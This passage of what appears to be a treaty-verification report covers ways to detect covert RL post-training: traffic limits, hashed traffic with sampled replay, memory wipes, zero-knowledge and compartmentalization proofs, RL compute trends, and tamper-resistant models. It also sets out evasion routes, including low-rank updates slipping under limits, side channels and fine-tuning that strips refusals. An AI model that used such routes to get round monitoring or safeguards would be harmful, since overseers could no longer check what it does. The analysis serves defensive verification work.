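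Unlike inference, RL has to change the weights. Gholipour and colleagues stress that generating rollouts differs from ordinary serving, even though both use the same software. The slowest rollouts can hold up the next update, and the system has to supply token probabilities that agree with the trainer's calculations. The chips generating rollouts also need new weights, which an ordinary service has little reason to load every few minutes. In the system behind Mellum2, these chips recalculate their cache of processed text after every update.

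Even the system that Gao and colleagues built keeps a dedicated group of chips for training and sends the new weights to the serving chips after each step. The physical evidence therefore suggests that chips that generate rollouts have become very hard to tell from chips that serve users, but that the chips that update the weights still do work that inference does not.

This reply is convincing only if inspectors can monitor every chip in the run. Even then, they might have to find one or two racks among thousands, with detectors that nobody has tried on RL. If the updates happened at a hidden site, the monitored chips would run only inference, and their power draw might look normal. Inspectors would then need evidence from the weights entering the data center and the text leaving it.

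## Proving that monitored chips run only declared inference

Inspectors could make the operator prove what its chips are doing instead of inferring it from physical signals. The operator declares which model the chips run, and inspectors check that the text leaving the chips comes from that model. Rollouts may look like ordinary inference in a chip's power draw, but after the first update they come from changed weights, which will usually produce different text than the declared model would.

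Plan A depends on this approach. It would refit existing data centers so their chips could do only inference. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* page on further work reports that parts of this are in progress but more remains to be done. The methods apply only to chips inspectors know about, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording a data center's traffic, explicitly excludes undeclared hardware.

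### Limiting traffic between racks

Training requires much more communication between groups of chips than inference does. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1. In training, each group of chips would send about 1.3 terabytes per step, or roughly 100 gigabytes per second. In inference, a group of 72 chips would send about 1.4 megabytes per second, around 100,000 times less.

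Plan A would remove the fast network that connects racks for training and limit traffic on the ordinary one. A July 2026 assessment of the plan considers a limit of 10 megabytes per second for each rack. At that rate, an update to a trillion-parameter model, with one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send.

Developers can reduce this traffic by training several copies of a model separately and combining them only occasionally. The assessment estimates, from published figures for a 72-billion-parameter model, that this would reduce the slowdown to about a factor of ten. But that model was trained with only 20 copies, and a large data center might need thousands.

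Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested traffic limits on four A100s in two machines. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, text inference about 10 kilobytes, and image generation up to 700 kilobytes. When the machines exchanged updates once every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The bursts still reached at least 150 megabytes per second, far above the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. Loading a model also exceeded the limit, so inspectors would need to make an exception for it or check the weights on a server they trust.

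Simple software limits would take a few person-weeks to install, and they reveal the amount of traffic but not its content. But in the test, the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite another prototype, by the engineering company Amodo Design, that limits traffic with separate network processors.

The limit is much less effective against small updates. The table shows how long an update takes to send at 10 megabytes per second and one byte per number, if a low-rank add-on has 1/256 as many numbers as the model:

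| Model | Full update | Low-rank add-on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 28 hours | 6.5 minutes |
| 40 billion parameters | 67 minutes | 16 seconds |

RL needs less communication than pretraining, so traffic limits alone do not rule out covert post-training on monitored chips. They also do not affect training within a single group of chips. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal from the company Lucid Computing, would add a router that sends each customer's request to a randomly chosen group, making it harder for groups to cooperate on training.

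### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

Inspectors could also check the content of the traffic without seeing it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, proposes dividing a data center into pods of a few hundred chips and putting recording devices on each pod's outside links. For each slice of traffic, the devices calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic and a log of what it contains.

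Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data to a sealed room in the data center, where computers belonging to the operator, the inspecting state and a third party repeat the computation. The computers compare their results and release only a verdict. If the operator can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the declared model doesn't reproduce the recorded text, the parties investigate.

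With a list of approved models, this method can rule out large-scale use of covertly trained weights, including for rollouts. It can't stop a state from using an approved model's outputs as training examples on hidden chips, because the inference that produced them would pass every check.

Recomputation has to reproduce the original exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. *Sable* (2026), a paper on proofs of inference, points out that one changed token affects every later one. Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the weights, the software, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only this last number changes during ordinary use. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on a 4-billion-parameter model.

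The sealed room might need only three racks. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite two physical prototypes of the recording devices, but Cankaya's full system is still a design.

The operator would worry mainly about secrets leaking, because its weights and customers' conversations enter a room that contains a rival's computers. If those computers could leak 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take about 250 years. But a valuable training method or a private message could leak in seconds, so Cankaya would tolerate practically no leakage from the room.

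An operator might also try to send data past the recording devices, for example by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could keep such channels below a few kilobits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, sending a 40-billion-parameter model would take ten years, but sending a low-rank add-on for it would take two weeks.

### How few responses inspectors need to replay

If inspectors replay a random share *s* of all responses, and *k* responses came from forbidden weights, the chance of catching at least one is:

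chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If the replay computers have 1 percent of the data center's capacity and need ten times as much compute per response as the original chips, they can replay one response in 1,000.

| Responses from forbidden weights | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A serious RL run needs far more responses than this. The earlier example used 800 billion tokens of rollouts, or 80 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, and nearly all of them would come from modified weights. Inspectors would need to replay only about one response in 27 million to have a 95 percent chance of catching one of those. That is about 640 replays a day for the fleet in Cankaya's calculations, which has 200,000 chips and answers 17 billion requests a day.

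Sampling is much better than compute accounting at finding covert RL. An RL run may use a tiny share of a site's chip-hours, but it must generate millions of responses that the declared model would not reproduce.

Replaying random samples of traffic is less effective if a pod does all the training internally and sends out only the finished weights. A 40-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 80 gigabytes, as much as four million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Because the recording devices hash slices of traffic, a random sample is more likely to include part of a large file than any particular answer. Inspectors who replayed one slice in 27 million would still probably miss the file, but at one in a million they would have about a 98 percent chance of catching it. They could also require an explanation for every large file that leaves a pod.

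A failed replay doesn't prove that the operator cheated, because a faulty chip or a software error could also cause one. Cankaya wants the two sides to find the common causes of false alarms before a treaty takes effect and to agree on how to investigate the rest. Otherwise, a cheating state could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, or an honest one could face accusations over a bug.

### Periodic memory wipes

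A rack could accumulate the results of secret training in its memory for weeks. Wiping the memory periodically would erase them, and the operator could then reload approved weights.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how an operator could prove that a wipe was complete. Inspectors send the rack a short starting number, from which it calculates enough random-looking data to fill its memory. They then request the contents of random locations and allow about a millisecond for each answer. Recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536 calculations, and in Amodo Design's tests the server's main processor could perform about 41,000 in the time allowed. The rack can therefore answer in time only if it has stored the data, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

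The company has erased nearly all the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and measured the speed of the calculations on a server with H200 chips. From these measurements, it estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

The July assessment of Plan A reports that a first wipe test took about 24 hours, but this figure is extrapolated from a test on a single drive. Amodo Design filled a one-terabyte drive in an hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system, including its disks, has 15 terabytes. Writing to several drives at once might be faster.

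A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 3 percent of a rack's working time, while one of 24 hours would leave no time for work. Operators may therefore have to keep disks outside the racks. All connected devices must also be wiped together, or the operator could move data from one to another. Wiping reveals no secrets, because the inspectors see only the random data.

Wipes are most useful when combined with traffic limits. Conventional training of a 40-billion-parameter model needs about 640 gigabytes of working data, at 16 bytes per parameter. Under a limit of 10 megabytes per second, restoring that data after each wipe would take 18 hours. With low-rank adaptation, the trainer would have to restore only about 2.5 gigabytes beyond the approved weights, which would take four minutes. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what enters a rack after a wipe.

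### Accounting for compute and memory

In compute accounting, inspectors check that the declared work would use nearly all of a site's computing capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that capacity from power meters and other sensors outside the chips. The meters reveal little about the work itself, but recomputing a sample of it requires access to code and data. Inspectors would also need to know the highest efficiency the chips could reach on each job, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems that still need research.

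Inference is harder to account for because it leaves much of the chips' computing capacity idle. In the serving test by Gao and colleagues, even a complete record of the work would have left 81 percent of that capacity unexplained. An operator could fill the idle capacity with useless calculations that inspectors can check, but this would consume power and might slow the service.

Inspectors could account for memory instead. They would calculate how much memory the declared model needs, have the operator fill the rest with random data, and then test the memory as they would after a wipe. This would leave little room for full training, though possibly enough for low-rank adaptation.

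Inspectors would have to rule out answers from another machine, which might arrive only one or two microseconds later. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can detect which server's memory an answer came from. A timing device for each group of closely connected chips would probably cost far less than the chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could show that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, and later proves that those weights turn a given input into a given output. *Sable* explains that the guarantee rests only on cryptographic assumptions and that anyone can check the proof later. According to Cankaya, however, most current systems require the operator to reveal the model's architecture.

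The July assessment of Plan A found that proving a computation took over a million times as much work as running it. That test used very small models and reproduced the chip's rounding exactly. Proofs take less work for a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's processing of 2,048 tokens. The original computation would take about 0.4 seconds at 40 percent of the chip's full speed, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. But a whole-number version sometimes chooses a different token from the original, which gives a cheating operator some room to hide information in the text.

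Because inspectors need only a random sample, proofs might be acceptable even if they take a million times as much compute as the inference itself. An operator could then prove one token in a billion with 0.1 percent of a data center's compute. If the data center generated the 800 billion tokens in the RL example, the sample would include about 800 of them, and the operator would almost certainly fail the check.

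This calculation assumes that the operator can prove each token separately. If every proof must also cover 10,000 earlier tokens, it takes 10,000 times as much computation, and the chance of testing even one of the rollout tokens falls to about 8 percent. The operator might avoid this extra work by committing to intermediate results as the model generates text.

At zkLLM's speed, the sample could be much larger. Cankaya calculates that 100 of the 200,000 chips in the example fleet could prove about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. The sample would then include about 50 rollouts out of the 80 million. Proofs for a larger model and longer responses would take more time, so fewer rollouts would be checked, but even five expected checks would give a detection rate above 99 percent.

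*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of randomly chosen parts of a computation for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method tolerates some approximation, and the paper doesn't prove that every computation the method accepts would produce the same tokens. A proof that the declared model can produce an answer doesn't show that the operator's chips used that model at the time, so inspectors would still need hashes recorded when the text left the chips.

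### Proofs of compartmentalization

Inspectors might be able to rule out training without knowing which program the chips run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes checking for compartmentalization, a property that inference has and frontier training lacks. A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic can be divided into pairs of small inputs and outputs, and each output can be reproduced from its input with limited compute. The operator commits to the weights and the inference code in advance.

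An answer to a million-token prompt meets this standard, because anyone with the fixed weights and code could reproduce it from about 2 megabytes of input. The final weights from training on a trillion tokens do not, because reproducing them would take about a million times as much input and compute. Treating each training step as a separate computation doesn't help, because each step needs the results of the previous one as input. For a trillion-parameter model, those results come to 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the input for the answer.

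Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even if it used an algorithm designed to evade them. The checks would not require developers to reveal confidential information.

Covert post-training would be harder to exclude because it involves less data. Even so, the 2.5 gigabytes needed for low-rank adaptation of the 40-billion-parameter model is more than 1,000 times the 2-megabyte input, so strict limits might still reveal it. Allowing much larger inputs, such as long videos, would reduce that margin.

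Compartmentalization also doesn't show that the model is legal. A state could train a model on hidden chips, commit to its weights, then run it on monitored chips and still pass the test. The treaty would need another way to identify approved weights and a limit on how often operators may replace them. Allowing replacement only once a month would seriously obstruct RL, but allowing it every few minutes would not.

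### Allowing declared fine-tuning

Companies would still need to fine-tune models within the treaty's limits, so inspectors couldn't freeze the list of approved weights, but they could reserve some pods for declared training. Before a run, the operator would commit to the starting weights, data and code. During the run, it would save the model's state at regular intervals and give the inspectors a hash of each saved state. Inspectors could recompute randomly chosen intervals in the sealed room.

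If a run has 1,000 intervals and the operator did something undeclared in 100 of them, checking 30 at random gives about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. If the operator did so in only one interval, the chance is 3 percent. For reinforcement learning, inspectors would also have to replay the rollouts and any recorded responses from software tools.

Cankaya expects training to be harder to monitor than inference, because inspectors might have to enclose the entire training cluster or record the much heavier traffic between its chips. The small runs that MIRI's draft allows would be easier to monitor. A pod of 128 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP of ordinary fine-tuning in about nine days at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, without exchanging updates with any other pod.

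Recomputing a run shows that the operator carried out the declared training, but that training could still serve a forbidden purpose. Inspectors would have to check the code and data for such a purpose, and for tricks designed to fool partial recomputation. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could do some of this inside the sealed room and report only their conclusions. The AI inspectors would have to resist text written to manipulate them.

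Once a run passed inspection, the new weights could join the approved list, along with a record of the model they came from and the total compute used to modify it. A model trained on hidden chips would have no such run for inspectors to recompute.

MIRI's draft treaty requires neither a report nor approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Thousands of unreported models could therefore be legal, in which case inspectors couldn't treat unfamiliar weights as evidence of cheating. A treaty could let people make small modifications to models without permission but require them to register the new weights before using them in a monitored data center. Operators would also have to keep enough of the training record for inspectors to recompute a sample of the training.

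## Whether growing RL compute makes violations easier to detect

Checks on monitored data centers can't reveal training on hidden chips. Whether inspectors detect that training depends mostly on the size of the run, because they are much more likely to find thousands of chips than a few hundred. Developers have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning (RL) since 2024, which could make covert post-training easier to detect. If a competitive model now needs as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, a state that secretly post-trains a permitted model would also need many hidden chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

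The growth is real. However, it measures what leading companies choose to spend, and a cheating state may need much less.

### How fast RL compute has grown

Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that month, and its RL probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as its pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that over the following year, compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

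RL compute could not keep growing at this rate, because once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute makes the whole run use more than five times as much. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth to continue for not much more than a year.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, doesn't fit well with the argument that growing RL compute makes violations easier to detect. It probably took less total compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI used more for post-training. According to Epoch AI, new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. OpenAI therefore concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same at GPT-4.5's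 scale would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had.

OpenAI may have achieved 18 months of gains through post-training alone, without a new base model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from GPT-4o. Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

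By late 2026, RL had become the largest use of compute at the leading companies. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining fell from 67 to 7 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5 to 55 percent. Lambert, who develops open models, says complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming too expensive for most researchers.

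Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on December 4 and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs grow little. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

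McCandlish's figure is compatible with the SemiAnalysis estimate because his covers the training of single models, while a company's total also includes experiments and models it never releases. Chips also run slowly in RL, so RL may take up a large share of a company's chip time but a smaller share of its FLOP.

RL's share of training compute may not keep rising either. Radar Digital reports that the evaluator METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. An unreleased Anthropic model from November showed both a large drop in pretraining loss and a clear gain in ability (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). In the training model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls, so theory doesn't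 settle whether the share will keep rising.

### A lower estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-documented early case of large gains from RL, but estimates of its RL compute conflict. Epoch AI estimated that RL used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 percent of the compute used for pretraining, while Khatri and colleagues put it at 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75 percent.

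The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips. In 100,000 hours at full rated speed, it could perform about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so Epoch AI's estimate looks too high. At the 5 to 20 percent utilization that Denain and Wu assume for RL, it would perform between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

If the lower estimate is right, R1-Zero's run used somewhat less compute than MIRI's post-training cap, rather than six times as much. About 46 chips could have finished it in three months. DeepSeek's earlier experiments would add to the total, but R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics evidently came from a run small enough to hide.

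### How little a model learns from one rollout

The strongest theoretical support for the hopeful argument is the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which compares how much information a model can gain per unit of compute in pretraining and in RL.

In pretraining, each token provides up to about 16 bits of information, because it shows which of about 100,000 possible tokens came next. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Late in pretraining, the model already predicts most tokens well, so each token provides less information, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model writes a whole rollout before it receives a score that provides at most one bit.

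For the 40-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, RL takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token if the trainer uses every rollout, compared with 6 for pretraining.

| | Pretraining | RL with 10,000-token rollouts | RL with million-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gained | About 3 bits per token | At most 1 bit per rollout | At most 1 bit per rollout |
| Compute per token or rollout | 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP |
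| Information from 10^23 FLOP | About 1.25 trillion bits | At most 31 million bits | At most 310,000 bits |

Pretraining therefore provides about 40,000 times as much information as RL with the shorter rollouts, and 4 million times as much as RL with the longer ones. A score provides a full bit only if the model succeeds about half the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the average rollout provides about 0.0015 bits.

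A state that wanted a model to carry out month-long projects may not need an enormous amount of RL, even though the limit on information per rollout suggests it would. Ord points out that such limits are upper bounds on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A trainer can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per rollout. And a bit about whether an attempt worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a careless internet comment.

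Ord suspects that RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. Such narrowness would do little to protect a treaty, because a state may want only one skill, and 31 million scored attempts would give a model a lot of practice at it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to a related argument by Ord, who used two charts that OpenAI published for o1. In the charts, 100 times more RL compute raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 33 to 66 percent, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord inferred that matching the gain from inference with RL alone would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods have probably made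 RL more efficient since then.

Even if Ord's reading is right, poor returns at high levels of compute can help a small project. On the o1 chart, a developer with 1 percent of the largest run's compute still gets half that run's score.

Long tasks may also need less training on long rollouts than Ord assumed. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. A state with such a model could train it on shorter tasks and get part of the improvement on long tasks from permitted inference.

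### Curves of ability against RL compute

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL more carefully than outsiders can from OpenAI's charts. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and tested it on problems held out from training. The share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

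Here *R*(*C*) is the share solved after *C* units of compute, *R*₀ is the share before RL, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

With *B* = 2, close to the value for the researchers' own method in one comparison, training with a third of *C*_mid achieves 10 percent of the possible gain and training with three times *C*_mid achieves 90 percent. Most of the gain therefore comes within a ninefold increase in compute, and more RL on the same problems adds little after that. A company that keeps increasing its RL compute must be adding new tasks, longer rollouts, larger models or better methods, so its growing budget doesn't show that any one ability now takes more compute to train.

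Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only made the model approach the same ceiling faster. For example, doing the model's last calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which are each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At 5 to 20 percent utilization, the run used between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to MIRI's post-training cap. A run near the cap is therefore enough to trace most of the curve for a small model and one kind of problem. The study didn't cover long tasks with software tools, for which *C*_mid may be much higher.

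A stronger base model also needs less RL. Khatri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, and it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in chess, where the team could vary both stages of training with little compute. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on puzzles. Before the curve leveled off, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score by a similar amount, which was larger for models pretrained on more games. A check with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics gave the same pattern.

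Shen and colleagues calculated from these results that the best share of compute for RL rises with the total compute budget, from about 20 to 28 percent over the range they examined. Those budgets are tiny by commercial standards. The calculation is also for a developer that must divide its compute between pretraining and RL, as a company does, whereas a cheating state that starts with a permitted base model doesn't need to spend compute on pretraining.

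The curves would also help a state plan its covert training. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of a run and accurately predicted the second half. A state that did the same could abandon a poor method early and waste less compute. A treaty body could use the same technique to estimate how much a model could improve under a given cap on post-training compute.

### Frontier spending and the minimum cost of an ability

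The hopeful argument that growing RL compute makes violations easier to detect relies on conflating the compute leading companies use to build the best models they can with the least compute anyone would need to add a given ability to a permitted model.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If half of that went to post-training, it would have paid for roughly 3,000 to 12,000 RL runs at MIRI's cap, assuming $3 per H100-hour.

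The compute companies spend on RL can also grow while the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a company first reaches a dangerous ability with 10^25 FLOP of RL. If better methods then cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, the same ability takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP four years later, close to MIRI's cap. If they cut it by a factor of 10 a year, it falls to 10^23 FLOP in two years. Meanwhile, the company may have moved on to runs of 10^27 FLOP to develop something better.

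Part of frontier spending also buys things that a covert project could do without, such as good performance on hundreds of tasks. Lambert notes that many RL tasks now need a second model to grade answers that a program can't check. He adds that OpenAI has put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20 percent of the inference it monitors. The large shares of compute that Cursor added to Composer 2 and 2.5 are limited as evidence for the same reason.

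Better methods lower the minimum directly. *PocketRL* (Du, 2026) cut the memory needed for RL on a 7-billion-parameter model by 84 percent, which made it possible to train a competitive model of that size in less than eight hours on one consumer graphics card, for $4.71. Comparable models had cost more than 11 times as much. The example is small, and much of the saving comes from memory, but memory also limits the size of model that a small cluster can train.

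Hardware is also becoming better suited to RL. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Generating rollouts is the slowest part of RL, so the same number of H100-equivalents can probably support more RL than it could a year ago.

Pretraining is also coming to require less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting text with about a fiftieth of the compute. That is half of what GPT-3 took and well below MIRI's general cap of 10^24 FLOP. A state that learned such a method could secretly build its own base model with a run of a size once typical only of post-training.

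### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation avoids the inefficiency that Ord describes because the student model learns from every token of a teacher's answer rather than from one score at the end. Training the 40-billion-parameter model on a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. This is about a fortieth of MIRI's post-training cap and below the level at which its draft requires a report. The teacher needs additional compute to write the solutions, but that is inference, and someone else has already used the much larger amount of compute needed to train the teacher.

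DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers now use distillation within their own post-training. Lambert describes a method in which a developer trains a separate specialist model for each field, then has one student model learn from all of them. The student writes the answers, and training moves its prediction for each token closer to the teachers' predictions. DeepSeek V4 is among the models trained this way.

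Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on standard tests than in other work. Distillation also requires a teacher model that already has the desired ability, or records of that model's answers. It is therefore most useful for catching up with an existing model. If a treaty stopped frontier development, a violator who caught up with the best existing model would have no stronger one to distill.

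A state can also save compute by choosing a permitted model whose developer has already done most of the RL. GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 all came from post-training, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets those gains without repeating the run. Open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks by about six or seven months, so much of the capability that leading companies gain from RL soon appears in free models, at least in that field. If a treaty stopped new releases, states would get no further gains this way, but they would keep the models they already had.

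The argument that growing RL compute makes violations easier to detect is therefore weak for abilities that some model already has, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It is much stronger for abilities beyond the present frontier, such as running an AI research program without human help. For those, a state would have no model to distill the ability from, no model with most of the training already done, and no published method known to work. It might have to use as much compute as a leading company would, or more. MIRI's main fear is superintelligence, so growing RL compute may help most in detecting the violations its treaty most needs to prevent.

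### Whether inspectors could see a large RL run

Even when a state needs a large RL run, the run may be harder to find than a pretraining run, although it takes more hardware for the same number of FLOP. At 5 to 20 percent utilization, 10^25 FLOP of RL would occupy about 1,600 to 6,300 H100s for a year, compared with 900 to 2,100 for pretraining at 15 to 35 percent. But ordinary pretraining works best with all the chips in one place, while most chips in an RL run only generate rollouts and may not need to be together.

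The chips that generate rollouts can work with slightly outdated weights. Khatri and colleagues let them fall up to eight updates behind the training chips, which worked best of the settings they tried. Cursor's rollout clusters were on different continents. If a state divided the 10^25 run among twenty sites, each would have about 80 to 320 H100s, a size that Scher and colleagues regard as hard or uncertain to find.

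Spreading the work across more sites doesn't reduce the total number of chips. Inspectors who track chips from the factory could still notice several thousand missing if they began with a good inventory. Using more sites also means regular transfers of model weights between places with no declared connection, and more staff who might reveal the violation.

Growth in RL compute makes violations on monitored chips easier to detect. A longer run generates more responses from changed weights, so replaying a random sample is more likely to catch one. Tasks that use tools increase the number of responses further, because a single rollout may involve hundreds of exchanges. In one day of a Microsoft production run that Lambert cites, the median software engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes and had 249 turns.

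### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful missing measurement is how dangerous ability changes with post-training compute in the strongest permitted models. A treaty body could train each model with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP of RL, using the best known method, and test it after each run. At $3 per H100-hour, the three runs would cost about $5 million to $19 million per model and field, not counting experiments. If the ability appeared only near 10^24 FLOP or above, a cheating state would need a cluster that inspectors had some chance of finding. If it appeared at 10^22, the size of commercial runs would not affect how easily inspectors could detect a violation.

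The body would have to repeat the tests every year on the same base models to measure how fast the minimum falls. It should also run them with and without a stronger teacher model to see how much protection a state's lack of a teacher provides.

Better disclosure by companies would help show how much compute frontier developers use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic itself. Company totals are not enough, because negotiators would need the FLOP and chip-hours of RL for individual models, separated from the compute used for experiments and monitoring.

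The size of a covert project also depends on how much experimentation a follower can avoid, which could change it by a factor of several. In theory, a company that learns from the leaders should use a larger share of its research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI found this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and considers the evidence inconclusive.

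## Base models that resist modification as a treaty condition

A treaty could try to raise the minimum compute needed to add a dangerous ability to a model, which depends partly on the base model. Before publishing a new model's weights, a developer would have to show that nobody could train it with little compute to do what the treaty forbids. A covert project would then need more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find. Current methods fall far short of this. The best-known result covers about a thousandth of the training that MIRI's draft allows without a report.

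### Tamper resistance as an attacker's budget

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a model withstands before it gains or regains an ability that its makers removed. Researchers usually count this training in steps, where one step is one update to the weights. Steps are hard to compare because one step can use a handful of examples or thousands. Tokens are a better unit, but a treaty that limits compute would need the amount in FLOP.

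A state would use whichever attack works best on a particular model. If *C*(*A*) is the compute that attack *A* needs to restore the ability, then:

tamper resistance = the smallest *C*(*A*) among all attacks open to the state

Testers can try only some of these attacks. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the effort needed to modify the model, but even many failed attacks don't rule out an easier one that nobody tried.

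Refusal training is a much weaker safeguard. It teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place, and OpenAI easily removed gpt-oss's refusals in its worst-case test. *TamperBench* (2026), which describes a common set of tampering tests, reports that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals, yet evaluators often test only the unmodified model. A safeguard meant to survive further training has to remove the knowledge or make it hard to relearn.

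### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

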